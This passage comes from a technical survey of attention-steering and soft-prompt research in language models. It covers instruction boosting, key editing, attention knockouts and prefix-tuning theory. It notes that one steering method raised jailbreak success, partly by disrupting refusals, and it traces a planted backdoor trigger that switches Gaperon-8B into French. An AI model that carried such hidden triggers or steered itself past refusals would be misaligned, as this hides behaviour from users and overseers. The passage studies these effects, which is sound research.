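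The jailbreak figure may overstate how well the model followed the instruction. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and one response generated with boosted attention to a request for a hacking tutorial contains no tutorial, only a statement that the speaker is "a malicious actor". A baseline listed only as "Random", among methods that add a vector to the model's hidden states, scored even higher, at 0.825, so some of the increase could come from disrupting the model's usual refusals.

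Strong boosts also made answers less relevant. In one example, the model was told to sound sad and asked how to define art. With a Spotlight target of 0.4, it expressed sadness but gave no definition. With InstABoost at a factor of 19, it still answered this question, though less fluently than at a factor of 3. But in its sad answer about the world's longest river, it wrote about tears and lost possibilities and broke off without naming a river.

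Guardieiro and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise success as long as the text stayed reasonably fluent. They did not consider relevance when making that choice, which may help explain why Spotlight looks worse in their tests than in Venkateswaran and Contractor's.

### SEKA and edited keys

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full table of attention weights, so a method like PASTA that edits the weights cannot use them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the keys of the chosen tokens before the model computes any scores. In simplified form, their method SEKA replaces a key $k$ with $k + gPk$, where $P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying in certain directions and $g$ sets the strength. The score for a query $q$ becomes

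$$\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt d} + g\,\frac{q^\top P k}{\sqrt d}.$$

The second term acts like the constant $B$, but it varies with the token and the query. It can be negative, in which case the edit lowers attention to the token. SEKA doesn't change the value vectors in the layer it edits, so it changes how much of a token's content a head uses, but not the content itself.

To find the directions, Li and colleagues paired the same passages with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, and compared the keys. They kept the directions most strongly associated with relevance, and edited only those heads whose keys differed enough between the two conditions. (The full method also uses a second set of directions, those least associated with relevance, with its own strength.)

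The tests covered three Qwen3 models and two Gemma3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On CounterFact, the models preferred the new fact in 38% to 55% of cases without boosting, 68% to 97% with PASTA, and 98% to 99% with SEKA. Gains were smaller where the models already did well. For example, Qwen3-4B's score for changing pronouns rose from 93.1 to 95.2, while putting asterisks around the instruction raised it slightly more, to 95.8. SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a run of 0.55 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds.

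Li and colleagues also replaced the learned directions with random ones, and SEKA still scored 95.0% on CounterFact with Qwen3-4B. A random projection keeps, on average, a fixed fraction of $q^\top k$, so the edit still tends to amplify preferences that the head already has. But when they also stopped selecting heads, the stricter pronoun score, which requires every pronoun to change, fell to 37.0, compared with 90.5 for the unboosted model. So the choice of heads mattered much more for following the pronoun instruction than for picking one of two facts.

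In another test, the prompt contained 30 passages, one of which held the answer to a question. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Boosting attention to roughly the middle two-thirds of the passages removed this weakness, but boosting attention to all 30 tended to make the weakness slightly worse. The benefit came from favouring some passages over others, and boosting attention to nearly the whole prompt does little of that.

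### A boost to function words

Dangal and Shakya instead raised attention to function words (articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks). They suspected that these words relay information through the text, each gathering it from nearby text and making it available further on. If so, extra attention to them should help a model use earlier text.

They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of all function words, in every head and layer of four models trained only to continue text. Any benefit should have appeared as a smaller "degradation" with distance. They detected no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, the boost helped by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but did slight harm at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. It harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B by up to 5 points.

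The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B is weak. It comes from only two random seeds, and the smallest constant, 0.1, did the most harm, even though it can raise a token's weight by at most 10.5% in the first layer. Chance is a likelier explanation than a real effect of the boost. LLaMA-3.2-1B also had only two seeds.

To check that the boost worked, Dangal and Shakya measured attention to function words five tokens back. With a constant of 2, it rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They did not measure attention at longer distances, where an attention sink might have absorbed the change.

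The increase is also surprisingly small. A constant of 2 multiplies the exponentials by 7.39, so in a single head the weight of each function word should grow by a factor of

$$\frac{7.39}{1+6.39\,\pi}.$$

For this to be only 1.16 to 1.24, function words would already need an attention mass of about 0.78 to 0.84. An average over many heads does not follow the formula exactly, because heads that already attend mostly to function words dominate the average. Either way, these weights rose far less than the 6.9-fold increase in the instruction example, so we can infer little from the experiment about the effect of a large shift in attention.

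It is also unclear what the percentage points measure. For an earlier experiment, Dangal and Shakya define degradation as the fall in attention weight with distance, and they do not clearly define another measure for this one. If they used the same measure here, the null results describe the pattern of attention and are not direct evidence about the models' predictions.

Their retrieval probe was a separate test of whether the fall in attention limits what a model can recall. Each trial contained four sentences with invented names, separated by filler text, and then a cue for one of the names. The model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen in 25% of trials by chance. Here are the results at a distance of 80 tokens:

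| Model | Fall in attention between distances 5 and 80 | Trials with the right name first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Of the three models Dangal and Shakya compare, the one whose attention fell least retrieved best, and the one whose attention fell most retrieved worst. This is the order one would expect if the fall in attention predicted retrieval, yet they conclude that it does not, and they describe the gap between LLaMA and OPT as the opposite of what the fall would predict. Three models that also differ in size and design cannot establish a link, but the comparison doesn't refute one.

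Comparing results within each model gives a better argument against the link. OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though average attention at those distances fell. However, the facts also moved further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between adjacent content words to approximate clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this disturbed predictions about a quarter as much as inserting random words did at a distance of 80 tokens. They argue that a new comma adds a position where the model can compute something, whereas a boost only redirects attention to representations that are already fixed. Those representations are not entirely fixed, however, because the boost acted in every layer. It therefore also changed what the function words drew from earlier text, and hence their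 keys and values in higher layers. The added position is still a real difference between the two experiments.

### Why some boosts work and others do not

The formula for the change in a head's output suggests two reasons why boosting instructions worked so much better than boosting function words. Boosting function words may have shifted less attention mass, as the small measured increase suggests. The difference between the averages, $\bar u_P - \bar u_R$, may also have been less useful for function words. The word "French" in "Answer only in French" carries information directly relevant to the task the experimenter measures. The commas and prepositions in an encyclopedia article carry many different kinds of information, and no single kind makes the next word easier to predict.

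Function words may also carry less information. In BERT, for example, common words have short value vectors, and boosting attention to such tokens mostly shrinks a head's output. Results from OPT-1.3B, the only model that the boost helped at any distance, give this explanation some indirect support. In another of Dangal and Shakya's tests, replacing prepositions usually hurt OPT's predictions more than replacing the same number of content words did, unlike in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

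The choice of heads probably isn't the main difference, because Spotlight and InstABoost also acted on every head and improved instruction following. Instruction tuning isn't necessary either, since PASTA worked on LLaMA-7B and GPT-J without it. Both models are larger than any in Dangal and Shakya's study, so size could partly explain the different results.

Sinks also complicate boosting attention to instructions. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to a sink at the first token, 0.06 to "French" in the system prompt and 0.24 to everything else. Multiplying the weight of "French" by 10 raises its share to 0.39. If the boost instead covers the entire system prompt, including the sink, "French" rises only to 0.077, the sink rises to 0.89, and the rest of the text falls to 0.03. Such a boost works almost entirely by reducing attention to the user's question. Spotlight would not intervene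 in this head, because the system prompt already receives far more attention than Spotlight's target.

One experiment could separate these explanations by raising attention, in the same model, to three groups of tokens in turn: the words of an instruction, an equal number of function words, and an equal number of random content words. Researchers would adjust the strength of each boost so that each group's attention mass rose by the same amount, then measure whether the model followed the instruction. If only boosting the instruction helped, the benefit would depend on the content of the tokens. Repeating the experiment with and without the attention sink in the boosted text would show how much of the benefit comes from taking attention away from the question.

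### What a successful boost can explain

If raising attention to chosen tokens makes a model follow its instructions, that shows the method can control that model's behavior on that task. It does not show that the model failed before because its attention to those tokens was too low.

Suppose an instruction takes effect only if its contribution through an attention head has a length of at least 0.3. Normally its attention weight is 0.10 and its transformed value has a length of 3, so the contribution is 0.3. In one failed case, the weight drops to 0.05, which reduces the contribution to 0.15. In another, the weight is normal but the value has a length of only 1.5, so the contribution is again 0.15. Doubling the weight fixes both failures, although reduced attention caused only the first.

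Successful responses raise the same problem. At a mass of 0.345, the boosted head might determine the language of the answer, while at its normal 0.05 it might contribute very little because other heads, or the French text already written, mostly determine the language. In that case, the boost shows only what the head can do when its attention is raised.

Raising attention to the instruction also doesn't show whether the instruction influences the response directly or is relayed through the tokens of the user's question. InstABoost and Spotlight boost attention to the instruction from both question and response tokens, which strengthens both paths. Boosting attention only from response tokens would test the direct path on its own.

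Venkateswaran and Contractor do give one example that points towards an explanation of ordinary failures. Qwen2.5 7B broke an instruction not to discuss investments when its average attention to the instructions was low, and obeyed after that attention was boosted. To test whether low attention explains such failures, an experimenter would measure attention in many ordinary successes and failures. They would then raise it in the failures, only to the level typical of successes, and lower it in the successes to the level typical of failures. If the first change usually made the model obey and the second usually made it disobey, on new prompts as well, low attention would be a good explanation of why the unboosted model fails.

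## Blocking attention to a learned soft prompt

Blocking attention can separate the direct path from prompt to response from the relay path through the question, which a boost that acts on every token cannot do. An experimenter can hide the prompt from the response while the question still attends to it, or the other way round. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, using a soft prompt that makes a model better at mathematics.

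### Training vectors instead of choosing words

A written prompt can only contain tokens from the vocabulary, each of which has a fixed embedding. Prompt tuning, presented in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), removes this restriction. It trains the vectors of a soft prompt by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen, so deleting the vectors restores the original model exactly.

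Prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*) trains separate vectors for every layer, whereas a soft prompt enters only at the bottom and the model computes its vectors in the higher layers. Li and Liang got much worse results when they trained only the bottom vectors. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) show that every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, but that neither holds in reverse. When they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without an exhaustive search.

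Zhang and colleagues' frozen student is the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B-SFT. The teacher is the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good answers. The soft prompt is 256 vectors of 2,880 numbers each, placed at the start of the system message. To train such a prompt, they collect correct solutions from the teacher and adjust the vectors to make those solutions more probable for the student. One such prompt raised the student's average score on maths tests from 76.5% to 89.7%, compared with 90.2% for the teacher, although they used the same tests to pick the best version of the prompt.

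### How far the prompt moves the student

For the mechanism analysis, the teacher, the student and the student with its soft prompt each answered 100 new maths questions twice. Zhang and colleagues then had every model read the same written solutions and predict each next token. They measured how far a model $A$ was from the teacher $T$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(T \,\Vert\, A) = \sum_v T(v)\,\log\frac{T(v)}{A(v)},$$

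averaged over all positions in the response. $T(v)$ and $A(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $v$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are "But" and "So", and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. A student that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a divergence from the teacher of 0.223 (using natural logarithms). If a prompt changes the student's probabilities to 0.38 and 0.62, the divergence drops to 0.030.

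The real averages were close to these. On the teacher's solutions, the soft prompt reduced the student's divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. On solutions written by the other two models, it closed 86.5%. Every model read the same text, so none of this improvement came from the third way a prompt can act, in which the words already written influence the next ones.

The prompt mostly made the student question its intermediate results. It raised the probability of tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark, and lowered that of "So" and "Thus". Zhang and colleagues therefore tried written instructions in the same position. An instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed 2.1% of the gap, and a longer one, which also asked for a second method, closed 1.6%. An instruction to read the problem carefully, with no mention of checking, closed 1.1%.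 The soft prompt's untrained vectors, which were embeddings of random tokens, closed 2%, so the instructions to check had almost no effect beyond that of random tokens. But the team tried only two wordings of these instructions, whereas training had adjusted 737,280 numbers for this purpose, so other wordings might do better.

The trained vectors can't easily be translated back into words either. In this model, training barely changed their direction: the cosine similarity between the starting and trained vectors was 0.999, an angle of about 2.6 degrees. Looking up the nearest word to each trained vector would mostly return the random tokens that training started from.

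### Opening one path at a time

Zhang and colleagues used attention knockouts to separate the soft prompt's direct influence on response tokens, which attend to it, from its indirect influence through the question. One mask let only response tokens attend to the soft prompt, another let only input tokens do so, and a third blocked both. They used 40 of the teacher's solutions and 20 from the prompted student, each cut to its first 4,096 tokens.

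They report the share of the soft prompt's improvement that each masked model keeps:

$$K(A) = \frac{D(T\,\Vert\, S) - D(T\,\Vert\, A)}{D(T\,\Vert\, S) - D(T\,\Vert\, S{+}P)}.$$

Here $S$ is the student and $S{+}P$ is the student with the unmasked prompt. On these 60 solutions, their divergences from the teacher were 0.213 and 0.032, so the whole improvement was 0.181. Multiplying each share by 0.181 and subtracting the result from 0.213 gives the divergence under each mask:

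| Tokens that may attend to the soft prompt | Share of improvement kept | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| All later tokens | 100% | 0.032 |
| Response tokens only | 80% | 0.068 |
| Input tokens only | 33% | 0.153 |
| None | about 1% | 0.211 |

In the last row, which serves as a control, hiding the prompt from every token returned the student almost exactly to its unprompted predictions, so the masking itself did little damage. It probably helped that the masks left the model's built-in attention sinks in place, since a head that could no longer attend to the prompt could still attend to the sinks.

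The soft prompt therefore worked mainly through attention from response tokens. But the response-only mask also allows relays inside the response. A response token could attend to the soft prompt in one layer, and a later response token could pick up the information from that token in the next layer. The 80% combines the direct path with these relays.

Such relays are quite likely in this model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every other layer lets a token attend only to a window of 128 tokens. After the first 128 response tokens, at the latest, new tokens can't attend to the soft prompt in those layers, but they can still attend to other response tokens that have attended to it. Zhang and colleagues found that response tokens took information from the prompt mainly in the early layers with full attention, so many later layers remain in which to pass it along.

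A stricter test would compute the earlier response tokens without the soft prompt and let only the current position attend to it. This would need a separate run for each position, but it would isolate the direct path from the soft prompt to that position.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The two partial masks keep 80% and 33%. These shares add up to 113%, so they can't be portions of a fixed whole.

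One explanation is that the response tokens and the question tokens take some of the same information from the prompt. Either path can then deliver that information alone, so adding up the shares counts it twice. This would also make opening a path add less when the other is already open. Opening the response path adds 79 points if the input path is closed but only 67 if it is open. Opening the input path adds 32 points if the response path is closed and 20 if it is open.

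The KL divergence can also produce this result without any redundancy between the paths, because for small differences it grows roughly with the square of the distance between two models' predictions. Suppose each path moves the student halfway to the teacher and the two movements add up. Either path alone then halves the distance, which cuts the divergence to a quarter and keeps 75% of the improvement, so the two paths' shares add up to 150%.

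As a rough check, one can take square roots of the values in the table, which gives a distance of 0.46 for the unprompted student and 0.18 with the full prompt, a reduction of 0.28. The response path alone reduces the distance by 0.20 and the input path alone by 0.07, for a total of 0.27. This is about what one would expect if the two paths made separate contributions in the same direction. But the calculation treats an average over many thousands of positions as if it were a single prediction, so it can't rule out redundancy. One could test for redundancy by comparing the changes that each path makes to the scores of individual tokens.

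In either case, the experiment shows that the response path achieves most of the improvement (80%) without the input path, and that the input path achieves much less (33%) on its own. These percentages are not shares of the total effect.

### Giving every response token the same average

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different response tokens receive different information from the soft prompt. They kept the response-only mask and, at layer 5, replaced what each response token received from the prompt with the average over response tokens. The share of the improvement fell from 80% to 28%, which corresponds to a rise in divergence from 0.068 to 0.162.

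The large drop after averaging suggests that what the soft prompt adds has to suit the position. If it added the same push towards caution everywhere, averaging would have changed little. For example, a push towards "Check" is useful just after the model has stated a result but not in the middle of a number.

Response tokens could differ in how much they take from the prompt or in which content they take, though. The prompt adds $\pi_t \bar u_P$ to a head's output, where $\pi_t$ is the prompt's attention mass and $\bar u_P$ is the average of its transformed values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tokens take different information, but they do not say whether their averaging removed differences in $\pi_t$, in $\bar u_P$ or in both. An experimenter could keep each token's own $\pi_t$ and average only $\bar u_P$. If the share then stayed near 80%, the amount would matter, and if it dropped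 to about 28%, the content would.

The averaging may also have done harm by adding a push towards "Check" in places where the trained prompt would have added none. Removing the prompt's contribution at layer 5 altogether would test this. If the model then kept more than 28% of the improvement, replacing the contribution with its average did more harm than removing it.

These results come from one soft prompt on one model, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 60 solutions contain many thousands of tokens, but tokens in the same solution are not independent, so the effective sample is much smaller. The difference between 80% and 33% is probably too large to be due to the choice of solutions, but a difference of a few points would mean little. They did not measure how many problems the masked models could solve, or what happens after the first 4,096 tokens, though a solution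 could run to 32,768. The result may not hold for written prompts, some of which act mostly through relays.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi's main result puts a limit on what any prefix can do within one layer. Take a prefix of one vector, and let $\pi_t$ be the attention weight that position $t$ gives it. For any other token $i$, the weight changes from $a_{ti}$ to

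$$a'_{ti} = (1-\pi_t)\,a_{ti}.$$

Every other token loses the same proportion of its weight. If a head gave "Australia" twice as much attention as "est" without the prefix, it still does with any prefix. By the earlier decomposition, the head's output becomes $\pi_t u_P + (1-\pi_t)\, o_t$, where $u_P$ is the transformed value of the prefix vector. Because $u_P$ is the same for every question and every position, the prefix can only move the head's output towards one fixed point, by an amount that depends on the text through $\pi_t$. Petrov and colleagues confirmed both equations on a head in the first layer of LLaMA.

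They then looked for consequences in very small transformers. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort digits in ascending order by attending to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning the model's weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. Prefix-tuning gave 0%, because descending order requires attending to the largest digits first and no prefix can reverse the order in which the model attends to digits.

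Another model learned four tasks at once: sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to every digit. Without a prefix, the input didn't indicate which task to do, but a one-vector prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two of the tasks, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Changing the weights instead, with the same number of trained parameters, reached 92% on this task in a smaller model. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may not be able to add new ones. In their further tests, though, some models reached about 50% on a related counting task that isn't a combination of the trained ones.

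The theorem covers attention in the layer where the prefix acts. The altered output then feeds the next layer, where it can change attention among the other tokens. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. If $\mu$ is the vector that the prefix adds in layer 1 and $\pi_i$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it there, the score from position $i$ to token $j$ in layer 2 contains the term

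$$\pi_i(1-\pi_j)\,\mu^\top H\, o_j ,$$

where $o_j$ is the layer 1 output at token $j$ without the prefix and $H$ combines the query and key matrices. This term is larger for some tokens than for others, so the prefix can make the second layer favour them. Only a change to the weights can alter $H$ itself.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found such changes in practice. They trained 32-vector prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removed the prefix's share of attention in the last layer and rescaled the rest. The pattern among the ordinary tokens differed clearly from the original model's. They looked at only one text from each of two datasets, but the theory predicts this result for a layer that receives altered vectors from earlier layers. They argue instead that prefix-tuning does poorly on large models because the prefix and the text compete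 for the same attention, so that a short prefix has little influence on a long text and a long prefix leaves too little attention for the text.

Petrov and colleagues also relate their result to the dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour. In the one-layer case, a prefix changes what the model does without changing how it distributes its attention over the question, so a heat map of the question alone would look the same for two opposite behaviours. A map that included the prefix would show how much attention the prefix gets, but not what it adds.

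### Comparing the theory with the averaging test

The theorem applies to Zhang and colleagues' soft prompt in every layer. Because the prompt comes before the question, its keys and values in each layer are the same for every question. Response tokens can differ only in their queries, and therefore in how much they attend to each of the 256 vectors.

If the prompt had one vector, every response token would receive the same content in varying amounts. Petrov and colleagues say in the body of their paper that a prefix of $n$ vectors can add anything from a space of up to $n$ dimensions. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that different tokens take different information, although the abstract of Petrov and colleagues' paper seems to conflict with it by describing the effect as a bias in a fixed direction. Each head in GPT-OSS works with 64 dimensions, and *Towards a Unified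 View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* points out that a prefix at least as long as a head's dimension can in principle change its output in every direction. With 256 vectors, the theorem hardly restricts the direction of the addition.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show how much a long soft prompt can do in a single attention layer. They choose sample inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with desired outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and build one prompt vector for each pair. The layer's output for a new input $x$ is then approximately

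$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}},$$

an average of the desired outputs in which the samples nearest to $x$ count most, with $h$ setting how near they must be. The fraction has the form of softmax attention, with the exponentials as the weights and the $y_i$ as the values. With enough vectors, the prompt can make the layer approximate any reasonably smooth function, even if the layer's weights are random. The relative attention among the other tokens never changes, yet what the prompt adds depends entirely on the input. The construction proves that such prompts exist, and leaves open whether training finds anything like them.

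Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix to make GPT-2 classify emotions, and found that in most layers attention was divided among the vectors in nearly the same way for every text. In those layers, the prefix therefore adds nearly the same content each time, despite having ten vectors. The researchers suggest that each vector must both attract attention and supply content, and that these roles conflict. Layer 3 was an exception, where attention to three of the vectors varied greatly between texts.

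If layer 5 of the maths model behaved like most of GPT-2's layers, averaging the content would have done little harm. But Petrov and colleagues measured attention only at the last token of the input, where the model performs the same task for every text, predicting a label. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the response tokens of long solutions, where the task varies greatly from token to token. Both findings can therefore be true, and measuring how attention is divided among the 256 vectors at each response token would show whether they are.

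Varying the number of vectors also gives some indication of how much variety the prompt needs. In separate runs on the same maths task, Zhang and colleagues found that a soft prompt with two vectors recovered 51% of the teacher's gain in test scores. Eight vectors recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90%, 256 recovered 93% and 512 recovered 88%. With two vectors, the content each head receives always lies on the line between two fixed points. About half of the gain therefore seems to need very little variety in content within each head, though the amount may still vary. This doesn't contradict the averaging test, because test scores and KL divergence are different measures, but it suggests that some of the drop from 80% to 28% came from averaging the amount.

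The theory also fits the kind of skill the prompt brings out. Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the model's weights, with about 10% more parameters than the soft prompt. LoRA recovered 95.7% of the teacher's gain, compared with 96.1% for a soft prompt trained on the same solutions. Changing the weights had succeeded in Petrov and colleagues' counting task, where a prefix failed completely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment it brought no benefit over a soft prompt, probably because the student could already check its work but did so too rarely. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar limit with an argument that doesn't depend on attention. It treats a prompt as evidence about which training task the model is facing, and finds that no prompt is enough for some new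 tasks, which require changes to the weights. The paper tests this on LSTMs as well as transformers.

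## Triggers and instructions whose influence passes through other tokens

The soft prompt worked mainly through attention from response tokens. For some other prompts, a token between the source and the output takes in the source's information first, and the output then hardly depends on direct attention to the source.

### A trigger phrase gathered into its last token

Gaperon-8B is a 32-layer language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor in it during training. Three Latin words, made up of nine tokens, make it switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the switch works in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They added the trigger to the end of English passages and, for the first response token, subtracted the average score of a set of English words from that of a set of French words. The median difference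 was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. Shuffling the nine tokens gave −0.5, so the trigger depends on their order. The order of the three words matters less. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70% of the time.

The trigger's nine tokens end the prompt, so the model computes the first response token at the position of the ninth, which can attend to the other eight. To find the layers where this position takes in information from the other eight, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise and then restored the original vector at the last position, one layer at a time. The French output came back mostly between layers 3 and 7. No single head in those layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

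They also zeroed the stored keys and values of the trigger tokens. When they zeroed one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 were critical. Zeroing from layer 0 upwards kept the output English however many layers they included. Zeroing only the late layers had no effect, and extending this downwards weakened the French gradually until layer 17. The last position therefore has to read the trigger early, but not in the top layers.

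Layer 0's role is easier to explain than layer 17's, since the trigger's information has to start moving somewhere. Restoring layer 17's attention output recovered 22% of the effect on average, but with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Switching off the layer's attention, or single heads in it, did not reliably stop the French output, and Kulumba and colleagues call the layer's role unclear.

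The zeroing itself may be part of the reason. Unlike an ordinary knockout, it leaves the tokens in the softmax. Their keys of zeros give scores of 0, so they can still receive attention. In a head where 100 other tokens have scores of −3, nine zeroed tokens would take 64% of the attention and add nothing to the head's output.

Between the early layers and the output, the signal stays at the last position in a form that doesn't resemble French. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of English and French sentences to train probes, simple classifiers that predict the language from the vector at a given layer. The probes identified real French at every layer, but they classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end. Restoring the output of the last layer's MLP alone recovered 62% of the effect, so much of the conversion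 into French happens there.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. Their own check weakens this conclusion, because different sentence pairs gave a consistent French direction only in layers 0 to 5. The layers where the probes fail to detect the signal therefore have no stable French direction for it to be at right angles to. It is safer to conclude that classifiers trained on ordinary French fail to detect the signal.

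They also argue that the whole effect passes through the last position of the trigger, because corrupting the vector at that position in any one layer stopped the French output. For the first response token, this result is partly guaranteed, because the model produces that token from the last position. That position is also part of the trigger, so corrupting it at the bottom of the model breaks the phrase. In a more informative test, corrupting any of the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onwards made little difference.

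An analyst who looked at attention in the top layers, where the model settles on French, would have learned nothing about the trigger. Blocking attention to the trigger in those layers has no effect, whether the weights are large or small. In layers 3 to 6, the last position attends to the later trigger tokens, with peak weights of 0.10 to 0.12. An analyst who looked there would have correctly identified the trigger as the source, but would not have learned how the signal travels through the remaining two dozen layers.

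Kulumba and colleagues measured only the first response token, which is a borderline case between the direct path and the relay path. Its position attends directly to the trigger in early layers, then carries the signal to later layers in its own vector. From the second response token on, the last trigger token could relay information from the other eight, or the French already written could keep the response in French.

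### Pictures and passages read through the instruction

Models that accept images represent a picture as a series of tokens in the context. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave such models a picture and a text passage that supported different answers to a question, along with an instruction to follow one of them. They built 2,000 cases and tested mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their knockouts blocked one group of tokens from attending to another in every head of three neighbouring layers at a time.

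Their measure looks only at the two competing answers, each represented by up to ten synonyms. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for those words, rescaled to sum to 1, and $\tilde P$ the same after the knockout. If $Y_p$ is the answer that the instruction calls for, the measure is

$$\mathcal I = \operatorname{sign}\bigl[\tilde P(Y_p) - P(Y_p)\bigr]\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, \tilde P).$$

The KL divergence measures the size of the change, and the sign shows its direction. For example, if each answer has only one form and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.9, a knockout that lowers that probability to 0.5 scores −0.37, and one that lowers it to 0.85 scores −0.01.

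Blocking attention from the generated tokens to the picture or the passage changed this measure very little, but blocking attention from the instruction tokens to them moved a lot of probability to the wrong answer. When the model was supposed to follow the picture, blocking the passage's attention to the picture had much less effect than blocking the instruction's, so not all later text relays the picture's information.

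The instruction comes last in the prompt, so its tokens might collect information only because they are close to the response. To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided the instruction into words that name the source to follow and words that set the format, such as a request to answer in a single word. Blocking the format words from attending to the picture and the passage had little effect, while blocking the source words had a large one. This held when the two parts swapped places and when a long general system prompt came before or between them, so position alone can't explain the result.

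In the deeper layers, preventing generated tokens from attending to the instruction made the models follow it far less often. Preventing them from attending to the picture or passage it named had almost no effect. The instruction therefore influences the response directly, while the picture or passage influences it through other tokens.

Attention from the response to the prompt would have wrongly suggested that the model answered without using the picture, because little of that attention went to the picture. The high attention to the instruction would have looked like the influence of the instruction's words alone, but the vectors at those positions also contained information the model had taken from the picture.

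One weakness of the measure is that it ignores every word outside the two answers. If a knockout cut both answers' probabilities by a factor of 100, the score would be zero because their ratio would be unchanged. A captioning test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B partly makes up for this. Zhang and colleagues blocked one path in layers 14 to 16 while the model described a picture paired with misleading text. METEOR and CIDEr score a caption by its similarity to human-written captions.

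| Tokens blocked from attending to the picture | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Misleading text | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| Generated tokens | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Instruction | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The generated tokens didn't need to attend to the picture in those three layers, as long as the instruction could attend to it. But the scores in the bottom row are so low that the model may have stopped writing sensible captions altogether, and a fluent description of the wrong thing could score just as low.

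A narrower intervention is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues identified the heads that did most to favour the right source at the instruction tokens. In cases where the model had followed its instruction to use the text, they silenced 40 of these heads at those tokens, about 5% of all the model's heads. The share of cases in which the model still used the text fell by about 60%, while silencing 40 random heads had little effect. With 30 heads silenced, the model's score on questions about text in images rose from 63.1 to 63.3, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 66.9. The heads are therefore fairly specific to choosing between sources.

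The pattern also held in the larger InternVL3-14B and in DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### A robot arm with two routes from one instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the butter", and produces a short series of movements. It computes these movements at positions called action tokens, which are its response tokens. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why such models often reach for the place where an object stood in training, even after someone has moved the object.

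In their main model, $\pi_{0.5}$, image tokens and instruction tokens can attend to each other. (In a chatbot with a causal mask, image tokens could attend to the instruction only if it came first.) The instruction can therefore influence the movements in two ways. Action tokens can attend to it directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have attended to it. Zhang and colleagues blocked each path in every layer and head, in 200 simulated episodes where the requested object had swapped places with another, and recorded where the gripper first closed.

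| Path blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its training place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Instruction to image tokens | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Instruction to action tokens | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The left-hand column excludes two of the five tasks because, in those two, the moved object was where another object had been during training, so the arm could have hit it by repeating a trained movement. Completed tasks can therefore outnumber the closes in that column.

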